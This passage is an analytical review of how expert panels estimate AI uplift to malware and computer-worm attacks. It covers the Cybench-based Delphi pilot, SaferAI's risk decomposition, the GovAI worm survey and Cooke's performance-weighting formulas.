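Murray and colleagues' malware pilot shows the effects of these choices, because the paper includes the experts' individual answers. The organisers invited 20 specialists in cybersecurity and AI from research institutes, universities, companies and government. Eleven accepted, but two could not attend and two had to leave after the first hour, so seven answered every question. One of the nine participants was also a co-author of the paper.

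The organisers divided the participants into two groups. They put colleagues from the same organisation in different groups and made sure each group had people from both the public and private sectors. The groups worked separately, with the same materials and procedure.

The five Cybench tasks had first solve times from 7 to 330 minutes. The organisers chose tasks that were offensive rather than defensive, had some connection with writing malware and covered a wide range of difficulty. They stopped at 330 minutes because they considered the harder tasks less relevant. For each task, the experts received a summary with the first solve time at the top. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, drafted the summary, and one of Cybench's creators reviewed it.

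The 25% baseline came from professional forecasters in another study. The experts spent 15 minutes on each task, and each task was harder than the last. For the first seven and a half minutes, they read the summary and entered a probability in an online spreadsheet with brief reasons. They then spent five minutes reading and discussing one another's answers, and two and a half minutes settling on a final answer.

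### What the experts answered

Murray and colleagues fitted a curve through the average answers to show how the estimated success rate rises with first solve time. They report that the models of the time (OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all released in 2024) raised the estimated rate from 25% to between 30% and 35%. For a model that saturates Cybench, meaning it can solve practically all the tasks, they report 40% to 65%.

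The second range is wide, and the individual answers are spread even wider. The table lists every final answer from the paper's appendix, in percent.

| Hardest task the model can solve | First solve time | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28, 29, 28, 28 | 25.5, 30, 25.5 |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 45, 41, 35, 45 | 27, 28, 28 |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 40, 32, 45 | 30, 30 |
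| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 60, 55, 60 | 33, 33 |
| Frog WAF | 330 minutes | 70, 70, 75 | 38, 38 |

The two groups' averages are about one point apart on the easiest task and 34 points apart on the hardest. *Scalable Delphi* reports an average gap of 16.6 points over the five tasks, which agrees with the table. For Frog WAF, none of the five answers lies within the reported range of 40% to 65%. The range falls mostly between two clusters of answers, so it poorly describes what anyone on the panel believed. Frog WAF is also not quite the hardest task in the benchmark, since four Cybench tasks have longer solve times.

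Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that can solve hard technical problems would help them a great deal. Its members found the harder tasks impressive and thought they came close to the complications of real malware development. One wrote that a model able to solve the Frog WAF task would substantially raise the limit of what an attacker can do.

Group B thought competition tasks are isolated puzzles, whereas real malware development is "messy" and involves many connected problems at once. A model could be excellent at the puzzles and still add little to the success of a whole operation. The group also thought few people have the skill to build the software and working methods that get the best out of a model.

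Both positions are reasonable, and they concern the inference gap itself, so a more accurate Cybench score would not bring the groups closer together. Murray and colleagues suggest treating Group B's figures as a conservative lower bound. Two people's answers are weak support for such a bound, and other experts might well have given lower figures.

From the third task on, the split is between three people in Group A and two in Group B, because one member of each group gave no further answers. This is consistent with two participants having left after an hour. If one of Group A's three had shared Group B's view of Frog WAF, the plain average of all five answers would have dropped from 58% to 51% or 52%. The pilot is good evidence that informed people can disagree this much, but it is too small to show how common each view is among cybersecurity experts.

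It is also unclear how much of the split the discussions caused. Because the experts finished each task before starting the next, only their first answers on the first task came before any discussion. In those answers, Group A ranged from 27% to 35%, while Group B gave 25%, 25.5% and 75%. The first answers on the second task, given after one five-minute discussion, ranged from 35% to 55% in Group A and from about 25% to 30% in Group B. On Frog WAF, nobody changed their answer by more than five points after the discussion.

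Group A may have happened to contain the people with higher estimates, or the first few minutes of discussion may have influenced each group's later estimates differently. The organisers could have distinguished between these explanations by collecting first answers on all five tasks before anyone spoke. The ransomware study did collect first answers before discussion, but it had only one group.

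### Misread questions

The pilot lost two of its seven complete sets of answers because of the question's wording. Murray and colleagues talked to the participants after the workshop, found that two had misinterpreted the question, and excluded their responses. This was better than keeping answers to a different question, but excluding people once their numbers are known risks bias, since organisers may look harder for misunderstandings behind surprising answers than behind expected ones. The published table has five complete sets and two partial ones, so it evidently omits the excluded answers, and readers can't see how they would have changed the result.

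The answers that remain may contain misreadings too. On the easiest task, the Group B member who first entered 75% changed it to 30% after the discussion and gave no reasons. Such a large revision seems more likely to reflect a misunderstanding that the discussion corrected than a change of mind about AI. On the last task, another member of the group wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about whether the challenge was hard and more about whether it resembled a real network. This changed their interpretation of the question as much as their answer, so even after four tasks the expert was still working out what to estimate.

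The most consequential ambiguity was in the words "can solve". Some participants wondered whether the model solved the task once or consistently, and whether it had one attempt or several. Murray and colleagues noticed that people were answering with slightly different assumptions. A model that solves a task in half of its attempts has a 94% chance of solving it at least once in four independent attempts, so one expert could reasonably say it can solve the task while another considers it unreliable. Which view better fits a real attack depends on whether the criminals can retry without alerting the defenders.

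Experts also asked whether a task stood for all tasks with a similar solve time. Some tasks are merely tedious and others depend on a small piece of specialised knowledge, so solving them may reveal little about a model's general ability. One member of Group A considered Unbreakable more tedious than Network Tools and lowered their estimate from 45% to 40%. Another went from 35% to 32%. But a model that can solve Unbreakable and every easier task can't be less useful than one that stops at Network Tools. These experts were apparently judging the value of the particular skill, whereas the organisers meant the task to mark the upper limit of a model's abilities. The question allowed both readings because it did not state that the model could solve all the easier tasks.

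### The effect of order

All the experts saw the tasks from easiest to hardest, and some said afterwards that they felt inclined to raise their estimate each time. One wrote that they would grade the Frog WAF task "a bit higher than the previous one". An expert who does this is ranking the tasks and adding a step for each, so the final estimate depends partly on the number of tasks. Using ten tasks instead of five could produce a higher estimate for the same model.

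Some rise is correct, since a model that can do more should help at least as much. The bias can only be in how fast the estimates rise, and the pilot's design gives no way to measure that. Order was also not the only influence on the estimates. Among the five people who stayed to the end, the average went from 36% on Network Tools to 35% on Unbreakable, although the first solve time had almost tripled.

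The ransomware study's experts saw descriptions of all the tasks at once, instead of one after another. Murray and colleagues suspect that this format may also have encouraged steadily rising answers. One expert instead gave the same estimate at every level of capability for one risk factor. The expert may have thought the benchmark irrelevant to that factor, or may just have found it quicker to fill in the same number.

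Researchers could test for an order effect directly by starting half the panel with the hardest task, or by showing each expert only one or two tasks chosen at random. If experts who saw Frog WAF first gave much lower estimates for it than the others did, task order would partly explain the high figures. Such a test needs far more experts than either study had.

### The baseline as an anchor

The pilot gave every expert a starting figure of 25%, and on the easiest task all seven final answers fell between 25.5% and 30%. Some experts added only fractions of a point. One of the first answers on Network Tools, for example, was 25.1%. An expert who gives that figure is expressing "almost no uplift" as a probability because the question requires one, not reasoning about criminal groups from scratch.

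These experts may have believed exactly that. One of them reasoned that a group with a 25% chance of success probably already had the skills that the easiest task tests. The same expert added that existing models could do such tasks, so if they helped substantially, one might expect some real-world effect. This argument is sensible, but it also shows how the pre-AI baseline gets confused with the present. The expert was judging a hypothetical comparison with a world without AI by looking at a world in which criminals already had it.

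Nobody can tell such reasoned answers from anchored ones, because every expert received the same baseline. Suppose an expert believes that the group would succeed 40% of the time without AI and 50% with it. They could enter 50%, which the analyst would read as 25 points of uplift over the supplied baseline of 25%. Or they could add their own 10 points to that baseline and enter 35%. Two experts with identical beliefs could therefore give answers 15 points apart, depending on how seriously they took the baseline. Asking for each expert's own baseline before showing the official one would expose the difference.

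In the ransomware study, one expert's estimate with AI was only a third of the supplied baseline, which, taken literally, would mean that AI makes the attackers much worse off. Murray and colleagues think the expert may have ignored the baseline, though the expert may also have seen it and disagreed. Anchoring on the baseline and ignoring it are opposite errors, and if some experts on a panel make each one, the spread of their estimates will partly reflect how they used the form.

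### The repair

Murray and colleagues rewrote the capability condition for their later work. They now define the hardest task a model can solve as one where the model succeeds "more than 9 times out of 10", can also solve the easier tasks, and usually fails or makes mistakes on harder ones. They also encourage experts to work out what broader abilities such a model would have, rather than concentrate on the skills in that one task. To make the tasks more representative, they pick them at regular intervals along the difficulty ranking, then swap some with their neighbours to cover more kinds of skill.

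This answers the pilot's main questions about reliability. It also rules out the interpretation in which a model that can solve Unbreakable could be less useful than one limited to Network Tools. Other kinds of difficulty remain.

Real models do not solve every task up to a certain difficulty and fail every harder one. In tests of five models by the UK's AI Security Institute, each could reliably solve at least 11 of the 14 Cybench tasks with solve times up to 32 minutes. So a model could fail on up to three of these and still occasionally solve a harder task. No level in the new definition describes such a model exactly, so an analyst has to choose the nearest one. Murray and colleagues used a single task, Labyrinth Linguist, to represent the state of the art in late 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of Cybench.

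The question also doesn't match the test. In the nine-scenario report, a model's level is the hardest task it completes when it has one attempt at each. A model that solves a task only half the time therefore has an even chance of passing. If it passes, the analyst would use the experts' estimate for a model that succeeds more than 90% of the time, which would overstate the uplift. Running each task many times would fix this. But a 90% standard can also understate the danger when attackers can retry, because a model that works half the time may be good enough for them.

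The instruction to infer broader abilities is necessary because criminals attack real systems, not competition puzzles. But Groups A and B disagreed about this inference. A member of Group A who imagines a model that reliably solves Frog WAF will picture a strong all-round programmer, while a member of Group B will picture a strong puzzle-solver that struggles in a real network. Under the new wording, both still have to imagine the model's broader abilities, with no evidence about which picture is right.

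Researchers could supply more of that evidence by describing an actual model in detail, including its results on longer and more realistic tasks. A commenter on the SaferAI post thought that benchmark scores were not very informative about the potential impact of Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's models, and that experts would do better with richer information. But estimates about one model can't be carried over to the next, so the panel would have to meet again for every important release. According to the SaferAI post, the human panel for a single ransomware scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks.

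## Asking about parts of the risk or about the total, and the survey on computer worms

Organisers also have to decide how much of the risk a question should cover. The malware pilot covered one step of one kind of attack, but a regulator usually wants to know the total damage over a year. Organisers can ask about each risk factor and multiply the answers, or describe the AI model to the experts and ask for the total directly.

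In SaferAI's models, the multiplication is:

expected annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Suppose 200 gangs each make 50 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $400,000. The expected damage is $200 million a year. If AI raises each gang's attempts to 75 and the success rate to 8%, the damage becomes $480 million. The analyst can report that damage is 2.4 times as high because there are 1.5 times as many attempts and each is 1.6 times as likely to succeed. An expert asked only for the total damage might also say $480 million, but the analyst could not tell from that number how much of the increase came from more attempts.

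### The case for each design

When SaferAI described its method online, the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger objected that experts would probably do better at estimating the total. He suggested showing them the new model, along with everything testers know it can do, and asking them to estimate the median annual damage.

Roger's main reason was that the factors affect one another. If an attack becomes very profitable, many more criminals will try it. If losses mount, companies will spend more on defence, which will make later attacks less profitable. He also mentioned government intervention, attacks that only AI makes possible, and defenders who use AI to find flaws in their own software. Experts can allow for all of this, at least roughly, when they estimate the total, but not when they estimate the chance of one step.

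Leaving out these connections can cause large errors. Suppose a new kind of attack is equally likely to be barely profitable, with 100 successes causing $1 million in damage each, or very profitable, with 1,000 successes causing $10 million each. The expected damage is $5.05 billion. But an analyst who multiplies the average number of successes (550) by the average damage per success ($5.5 million) gets $3.03 billion, which is 40% too low. If defenders instead respond to a wave of attacks by limiting the damage from each, multiplying the averages gives an estimate that is too high.

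SaferAI replied that experts in its workshops had found narrow questions easier to reason about and agree on. With a broad question, each expert may imagine a different scenario, and the organisers can't tell whether the experts disagree about AI or are answering different questions. A model made of separate factors also helps defenders decide where to spend money, because it shows which steps AI helps attackers with most.

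Roger considered agreement a bad reason to prefer narrow questions, because experts who agree on every part but would disagree on the total must disagree about how the parts fit together. The organisers' model then hides that disagreement, and most of the experts might reject the model if asked. SaferAI answered that experts might disagree on the total only because they had pictured different scenarios. But it conceded that this variety could be useful, since averaging the experts' answers would also average over many assumptions about the future. It said it had not tested the idea.

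The malware pilot gives SaferAI's argument mixed support. The two groups still ended up with very different estimates, even though the question was about as narrow as these questions get. But the organisers could see why the estimates differed, which would have been harder if each group had estimated annual damage instead.

SaferAI also acknowledged that the benefit of easier questions might disappear when the analyst combines the answers, because the errors build up. Suppose each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors are unrelated. Some errors will cancel out, so the product of n estimates will typically be wrong by a factor of about 2 to the power √n, which is 4.7 for five estimates and 9 for ten. Errors in the same direction don't cancel out, so if ten estimates are each 20% too high, their product is 6.2 times the true value. Decomposition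 can still be the better choice, but only if experts' direct estimates of the total would be even further off.

SaferAI could add terms to its models for the connections between factors, but experts would have to estimate those too. It would like to use both designs and look for places where the totals differ. So far, the cost of experts' time has prevented this.

### Whether decomposition improves accuracy

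SaferAI took its evidence for asking narrow questions from a standard elicitation textbook, which cites studies from 1988 to 1996. SaferAI pointed out that these studies are old and may not apply to its kind of model. Later reviews cite similar results from business forecasting. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) describes a 1990 experiment with a program that made people identify the trend and the seasonal pattern in a series of figures before they forecast the next ones. Their forecasts were significantly better than unaided judgment and about as good as statistical methods. But those people had past data for each component, which experts on AI uplift mostly lack.

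An experiment on predicting other people's decisions is closer to this problem. Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, asked 96 people in Spain three questions in April 2019. One was whether Theresa May, then the British prime minister, would call an election within 30 days. Participants first estimated the probability directly. They then estimated the lowest chance of winning at which May would call an election, and her actual chance of winning. Finally, they answered the direct question again.

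The researchers combined the two middle answers using four rules. The strictest gave a 100% chance that May would call an election if her chance of winning exceeded the chance she needed, and 0% if it fell short. This rule did worse than the direct forecasts. The other three turned the difference between the two answers into a more moderate probability, and all did better than the direct forecasts. Whether the answers improved on a direct forecast therefore depended on how the analyst combined them, which supports Roger's concern about models chosen by the organisers.

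Even the success of the three moderate rules may have had little to do with decomposition. One of them always gives a probability between 27% and 73%, and overconfident forecasters often gain from any rule that pulls their forecasts toward 50%. Gomez and colleagues found that recombination helped the worst forecasters and harmed the best, as such a pull would. About half of the recombined forecasts still scored worse than an answer of 50%. The participants were also members of the public, not specialists.

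About 30% of participants changed their direct forecast after thinking about the parts, and the revised forecasts were more accurate on average. There was no comparison group of people who simply reconsidered their forecasts, so thinking about the parts may not be what improved them. Still, the result suggests a compromise in which organisers ask experts to work through the factors and then give their own total, without multiplying the factors for them. Roger would probably accept this, since he favoured experts using explicit models to explain their predictions.

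Halstead and Righetti conclude from the wider forecasting literature that breaking an estimate into parts helps in some cases, but that simple models generally match or beat complex ones, especially when data are scarce. Each extra factor also gives the researchers another choice that can influence the result and is hard for readers to check. For their study of computer worms, they therefore built a small model and also asked respondents to estimate the total risk directly.

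### How the worm survey worked

A worm is malicious software that spreads from one computer to another by itself. Halstead and Righetti studied worms that destroy or encrypt data, such as WannaCry and NotPetya. They put the damage from these two worms in 2017 at roughly $1 billion and $10 billion, respectively. Both relied on attack code that had leaked from the US National Security Agency. Halstead and Righetti call such code an elite exploit, meaning that it takes control of software on more than 10 million systems without the victims having to click on anything. They argue that developing it is the hardest part of building such a worm. Individual hackers regularly released worms that spread widely until 2005, while security was weaker, so many people would probably do so again if they could.

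GovAI ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They invited 33 people by email and paid participants about $700 on average. In the first wave (July and August 2025), 13 superforecasters and eight cybersecurity experts replied, though two experts answered only a short version. In the second wave (December 2025 and January 2026), 13 superforecasters and only four experts replied. The experts were a convenience sample, and some had commented on drafts of the study.

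All respondents received a 16-page briefing that left out the authors' own estimates, to avoid anchoring. Before the survey, the authors tested the questions in two rounds and revised wording that people misread. Respondents did not discuss their answers with one another or with the authors, so this was neither a Delphi study nor an IDEA panel. Halstead and Righetti list the lack of discussion among the survey's limitations and suggest a Delphi process for future versions.

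Respondents considered two scenarios. In the baseline, AI improves no further. In the other, a study at the end of 2025 finds that access to frontier AI enables 25% of moderately skilled individual hackers (OC2 on RAND's scale) to find a suitable flaw and develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. Unless told otherwise, respondents were to assume that anyone could download the AI model and that it had no safeguards.

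First-wave respondents answered questions about both the factors and the total. In the second wave, the researchers asked only about the factors and extended the period from three months to a year. They also wanted to let people update their estimates after Anthropic published a report on the misuse of its models. The published factor estimates come from the second wave and the published totals from the first. The two sets were collected in different months, and the groups of experts were partly different, so any gap between the sets may have causes other than the design of the questions.

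### The model, with one line worked through

The model has five classes of attacker, from hobbyists (OC1) to the most capable states (OC5). For each class i, the chance of an attack in a given year is:

pᵢ = capabilityᵢ × willingnessᵢ

Capability is the chance that a randomly chosen member of the class could launch a data-damaging worm. It is the product of two estimates, the chance of developing the exploit and the chance of completing the rest of the worm given the exploit. Willingness is the chance that at least one member of the class would launch a worm if able to. The chance that at least one class attacks is:

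P(attack) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

The model calculates P(attack), the probability of at least one attack in a year, by multiplying together each class's probability of not attacking and subtracting the result from 1. Adding the five probabilities of attack would double-count years in which more than one class attacks. Expected damage is P(attack) times the damage from one attack, and uplift is the expected damage with the new capability minus the baseline. The model counts only the first major attack of the year because that attack might lead to better defences or copycats.

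In the authors' own estimates for OC2, the individual professional hackers, the chance of developing the exploit without further AI progress is 0.1%, the chance of completing the rest is 8%, and willingness is 85%. Multiplying these gives about 0.007%, or one attack in 15,000 years. If an attack does $10 billion of damage, the expected annual damage from this class is $680,000.

If the hypothetical study found that 25% can develop the exploit and nothing else changed, the product would be 25% × 8% × 85%, or 1.7%, and the expected damage would be $170 million. If AI also raised the chance of completing the rest of the worm from 8% to 50%, the expected damage would be more than $1 billion. Halstead and Righetti think an AI that was good at exploits would probably be good at the other tasks too, but the condition does not specify this, so each respondent has to decide whether to assume it.

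The model also has no separate factor for the number of attackers, so it could greatly understate the risk from large groups of weak attackers, which are the ones the condition is about. Survey respondents estimated that there are 10,000 to 100,000 OC2 hackers. If a quarter of them could develop the exploit and 8% of those could finish the worm, 200 to 2,000 people would be capable of an attack. Even if only one in 100 of them were willing, there would be 2 to 20 attackers, and a worm would be close to certain. The model gives 1.7% because it assumes that every member of a class has the same ability, so either all of them are capable or none are. The authors write that, in retrospect, including a factor for the number of attackers might have been better.

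### Where the estimates differed

The table gives the median estimates for the baseline scenario, in percent. Each cell lists the medians for the authors, the experts and the superforecasters, in that order. The last column is the product of each group's medians in the three columns before it.

| Class | Can develop the exploit | Can complete the rest | At least one is willing | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
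| OC1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 99, 90, 99 | 0, 0, 0 |
| OC2 | 0.1, 0, 0.5 | 8, 0, 7 | 85, 85, 99 | 0.007, 0, 0.03 |
| OC3 | 6, 1, 25 | 33, 5, 50 | 4, 60, 90 | 0.08, 0.03, 11 |
| OC4 | 33, 27, 70 | 100, 55, 95 | 4, 57, 18 | 1.3, 8.5, 12 |
| OC5 | 95, 94, 95 | 100, 98, 99 | 3, 35, 5 | 2.9, 32, 4.7 |

The authors, the experts and the superforecasters all agree that hobbyists are willing but unable and that the strongest states are able. They differ most over the willingness of organised groups and states, and over how capable the classes in the middle are. The authors estimate the willingness of OC3 groups at 4%, while the experts estimate it at 60% and the superforecasters at 90%. The authors reason that criminal gangs avoid attacks that would bring heavy police attention, and they know of no gang that released a worm expecting it to cause destruction on a national or global scale. OC3 also includes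 terrorist organisations, which might not care about the police, but none has launched a major worm.

Individual answers varied even more. Some experts gave OC4 states a 1% to 5% chance of being able to develop the exploit, while several others gave them more than 50%. With four experts, each median is the midpoint between the two middle answers. Where the evidence on capability was ambiguous, the authors moved their own estimates toward those of the respondents, so some of the agreement on capability results from that adjustment.

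Combining the products with the formula gives a baseline chance of a major worm attack of about 4% a year for the authors, 26% for the superforecasters and 38% for the experts. Two such attacks since 2009 imply a rate of about 13% a year. These figures are rough, since multiplying medians does not give the median of a group's combined answers, but they do show that the groups were worried about different attackers, which estimates of the total alone could not have revealed. Most of the risk comes from the strongest states in the experts' figures, and from OC3 and OC4 in the superforecasters'. A government that believed the experts might concentrate on deterring Russia or China, while one that believed the superforecasters would also have to consider criminal groups and smaller states.

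Halstead and Righetti ran the model many times with values drawn from the range of estimates. They set the damage from one attack themselves, at $1 billion to $150 billion for the respondents' versions, because they considered this a question of economics rather than cybersecurity. They based the upper end on scenarios from the insurance market Lloyd's. In the model, the condition raises expected damage from the first major worm by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. For each group, the upper end of the 90% interval is 10 to 100 times the lower end.

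### What respondents said about the total

Respondents answered two questions about the total. The first was about the chance of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026. The second was about how likely total damage from all such worms that year was to fall within various ranges. Each probability was multiplied by the damage for its range and the results were added up, and respondents could correct the sum if it didn't match what they believed. The table gives the medians.

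| | Experts, baseline | Experts, with the condition | Superforecasters, baseline | Superforecasters, with the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a $10 billion attack in 2026 | About 12% | 41% | About 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all worms in 2026 | $15 billion | $67 billion | $10 billion | $33 billion |

Experts gave higher figures than superforecasters throughout, but both groups thought the condition would multiply the risk by roughly three to five. Respondents explained that the condition would remove the main obstacle for many people who are less restrained than states. They also thought less skilled attackers were more likely to cause enormous damage by accident. Several expected a dangerous period after the capability first appeared, before defenders had benefited from it.

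The absolute figures depend much more on which question is asked. Halstead and Righetti converted the baseline probabilities into expected annual damage of $2.4 billion for the experts and $990 million for the superforecasters, assuming that a $10 billion attack would do between $10 billion and $100 billion of damage. When the same people estimated damage from all worms, the figures were about six and ten times as high. The second question also covers smaller and repeated attacks, but Halstead and Righetti doubt that this explains the gap, since the largest worms should account for most of the harm. They call the higher baseline figures implausible and give them less weight. The historical record suggests damage of about $1 billion a year.

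The format of the second question may be partly to blame. The median superforecaster gave one of its ranges, $1 trillion to $10 trillion, a 0.1% chance at baseline. That adds between $1 billion and $10 billion to the forecaster's expected damage, depending on which value in the range the analyst uses. Few people can tell a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 10,000 chance, yet the choice between them could change the total by billions of dollars.

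The two designs give similar increases if one uses the question about a $10 billion attack. Multiplying the converted baseline figures by 3.5 for the experts and 3 for the superforecasters gives increases of about $6 billion and $2 billion a year, both within the model's range of $1 billion to $10 billion. The question about all worms implies increases of $52 billion and $23 billion. In this survey, the way the question about the total was asked mattered more than the choice between asking for the total and asking for the parts.

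Experts' views of the total depended heavily on the wording, which counts against Roger's position but doesn't establish that decomposition is more accurate. The researchers chose the damage figures on both sides of the comparison. The model's formula also assumes that AI gives defenders no benefit, whereas respondents could allow for one when they estimated the total. No one will score the answers, because the questions concerned a hypothetical study. The superforecasters had earned their records on questions about world events, whose outcomes could be checked.

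The rough agreement on a three- to fivefold increase is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all respondents had read the same briefing, which described the threat from the authors' point of view. A better test would split one panel at random and ask half for the factors and half for the total, using a quantity that the organisers could check a year later, such as the number of ransomware attacks on hospitals.

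### Safeguards and early access for defenders

The authors also asked how two policies would change the risk of a $10 billion attack once the condition held, compared with letting anyone download the model without safeguards:

- **Safeguards:** The company keeps control of the model, trains it to refuse requests for exploits and tries to block ways around the refusals.
- **Early access:** The same safeguards apply to the public for four months, while vetted defenders use an unrestricted version. The company then releases the unrestricted model to everyone. The defenders include Microsoft, Apple, Google, Meta and three groups of security researchers.

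The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought each policy would reduce the risk. But respondents disagreed widely about how much, and some expected only a small effect.

The experts thought safeguards would mostly stop hobbyists and individual professionals, since stronger attackers could get around them. Many worried that a capable group would steal the model, remove its restrictions and sell exploits to others. Weaker attackers would then benefit without having to defeat the safeguards. Companies would also have trouble telling criminals from legitimate researchers, who make similar requests.

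Respondents often doubted that four months of early access would be enough, because defenders might have too many flaws to fix and no easy way to decide which mattered most. Halstead and Righetti estimate that, for widely used software, 90% of users install a fix within two weeks to three months of its release. A flaw found in the first month could therefore be fixed on most computers before attackers got the model, but one found in the fourth month would probably still be open on many. Some respondents thought the eventual release would cancel out the benefit, since attackers could keep using the model to look for new flaws.

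These answers compare both policies with the most permissive kind of release. They provide little evidence on whether early access is better than keeping the safeguards permanently, which is closer to the choice facing a company with a restricted model. No clear consensus emerged on which policy was best.

### A hypothetical trial as the condition

The condition in the worm survey is a hypothetical study result that shows what people achieve with the AI, rather than which benchmark tasks it can solve. Respondents therefore don't have to guess whether a model that solves competition puzzles could develop a real exploit, or whether an ordinary hacker could get it to do so. This removes part of the inference on which the malware pilot's two groups disagreed. AI companies can also see from the condition which ability to test for.

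The condition closes only part of the gap, because it specifies only how far one class of attacker gets with one task. Respondents still have to judge how much the same AI would help hobbyists, gangs and states, and whether it would help with the rest of the worm. They could disagree about these judgments even if they all accepted the condition. Some said the result would probably mean that stronger attackers had improved too.

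The condition also leaves out how many of the hackers would have succeeded without AI, though the baseline estimates suggest that almost none would. It covers only one success rate, so if a real trial found that 5% of hackers succeeded, the survey would have no estimate for that result. SaferAI's panels give estimates at several levels of capability, so an analyst can at least interpolate between them.

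The biggest practical drawback is that somebody would have to run the trial. It would take three months, and each successful participant would end up with a working attack on software that runs on at least 10 million systems. By the time the results came out, newer models might have replaced the one in the trial, as happened with RAND's 2025 trial.

Companies will have to infer from other evidence whether the condition holds. The survey's respondents expected it to be met years later, with medians around 2030, but Anthropic's Claude Mythos model showed large advances in developing exploits a few months after the second wave closed. Anthropic's tests measured what specialists with large computing budgets could do with the model, not what moderately skilled hackers could do with it. Halstead and Righetti could therefore say only that a freely available Mythos-level model without safeguards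 might meet their condition.

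## Seed questions and weighting experts by performance in Cooke's classical model

In Cooke's classical model, experts answer the target questions and also seed questions about other quantities in the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. When the analyst combines the answers to the target questions, experts who did better on the seed questions get more weight. The analyst can therefore measure how well experts estimate even when the target questions can't be checked, as in the worm survey, where no outcome will ever show whether the experts or the superforecasters were closer to the truth.

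Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, argue for performance weighting by presenting a choice to whoever commissioned the panel. Should an expert who was badly overconfident on the seed questions have as much influence on the result as one who was precise and well calibrated? They also argue that any problem suited to expert judgment must have seeds. For example, nobody tests how toxic a gas is to humans, but researchers have tested it on animals, and an analyst can ask experts about those tests. If an analyst can't find seeds, Cooke and Goossens recommend a more modest aim, such as describing the range of views in the field.

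### From percentiles to weights

For every seed and target question, the expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. The expert believes the true value has a 5% chance of being below the 5th percentile. Suppose a question asks what percentage of companies hit by ransomware paid the attackers, and an expert answers 20, 40 and 70. These numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals with probabilities of 5% (below 20), 45% (20 to 40), 45% (40 to 70) and 5% (above 70).

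Once the true answers to all N seeds are available, the analyst counts how many fell in each of the expert's four intervals and divides by N. This gives four observed shares, s₁ to s₄, to compare with the expected shares p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The relative information measures how far apart they are:

I(s | p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

It is zero if the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. An interval that contains no true answers adds nothing to the sum. If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, 2N × I approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard curve for how large such differences get by chance. The calibration score is the p-value:

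calibration score = P(χ² with 3 degrees of freedom ≥ 2N × I(s | p))

An expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. A score close to 1 means the true answers to the seed questions fall between the expert's percentiles about as often as those percentiles imply, and a score close to 0 means the percentiles are very probably wrong.

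Well-calibrated answers can still be too vague to use, so the analyst also scores how narrow the ranges are. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that covers every expert's percentiles and the true answer, and extends it at both ends, usually by 10%. If r₁ to r₄ are the shares of this range that lie in the expert's four intervals, the information score for the question is:

information score = p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

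If the full range runs from 0 to 100, the expert who answered 20, 40 and 70 gets an information score of 0.39, while one who answered 35, 40 and 50 gets 1.45. The analyst averages these scores over the questions, and uses a logarithmic scale for quantities that span several orders of magnitude. An expert can get a high information score by giving narrow ranges, whether or not they contain the true values.

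An expert's weight is the product of their calibration and information scores, or zero if their calibration score is below a cutoff. To choose the cutoff, the analyst tries different values, each time combining the remaining experts' distributions using their weights and scoring the result on the seed questions as if it were another expert. The analyst keeps the cutoff that gives the combination the highest product of calibration and information. In a common variant, the information score is calculated separately for each question, so an expert who gives an unusually wide range on one question has less influence there.

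### Two experts and ten seeds

Suppose two experts have answered the same ten seed questions. Expert X typically gives ranges like 20, 40 and 70, and Expert Y gives ranges like 35, 40 and 50.

| | Expert X | Expert Y |
|---|---|---|
| True answers below the 5th percentile | 1 | 3 |
| Between the 5th and 50th | 4 | 2 |
| Between the 50th and 95th | 4 | 2 |
| Above the 95th | 1 | 3 |
| Relative information, I | 0.044 | 0.751 |
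| 2N × I | 0.89 | 15.0 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.0018 |
| Information score | 0.39 | 1.45 |
| Product | 0.32 | 0.0026 |
| Share of the weight | 99.2% | 0.8% |

For Expert X, the relative information is 2 × [0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45)], or 0.044. Expert Y's ranges should have contained about nine of the ten true answers but contained only four. Y's information score is almost four times X's, but X's calibration score is about 460 times Y's, so X gets nearly all the weight. Any calibration cutoff above 0.0018 would remove Y. If X put the chance of a successful attack at 30% and Y at 60%, equal weights would give 45% and performance weights about 30%.

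Calibration usually dominates in this way because it can vary by several orders of magnitude within a panel, while information varies by a small factor. A single question can also change the calibration score substantially. If one of the true answers between X's 50th and 95th percentiles had instead fallen below the 5th, X's calibration score would have dropped from 0.83 to 0.31. An expert whose ranges contained all ten answers, five on each side of the median, would score only 0.55, because 90% ranges should miss occasionally.

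Being wrong in the same direction every time lowers the score much more. If all ten true answers fell between an expert's 50th and 95th percentiles, the calibration score would be about 0.001, which is worse than Expert Y's, even though every range contained the truth. This could easily happen with questions about AI. If all ten seeds concern one new model that turns out better than expected, every true answer could fall above the expert's median, and the formula would count that one surprise as ten separate mistakes. In a Dutch study of dike failure, Cooke and Goossens had 47 measurements, but several came from each measuring station, so they counted them as only ten seeds when comparing the experts' performance with that in other studies.

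### Evidence from past panels

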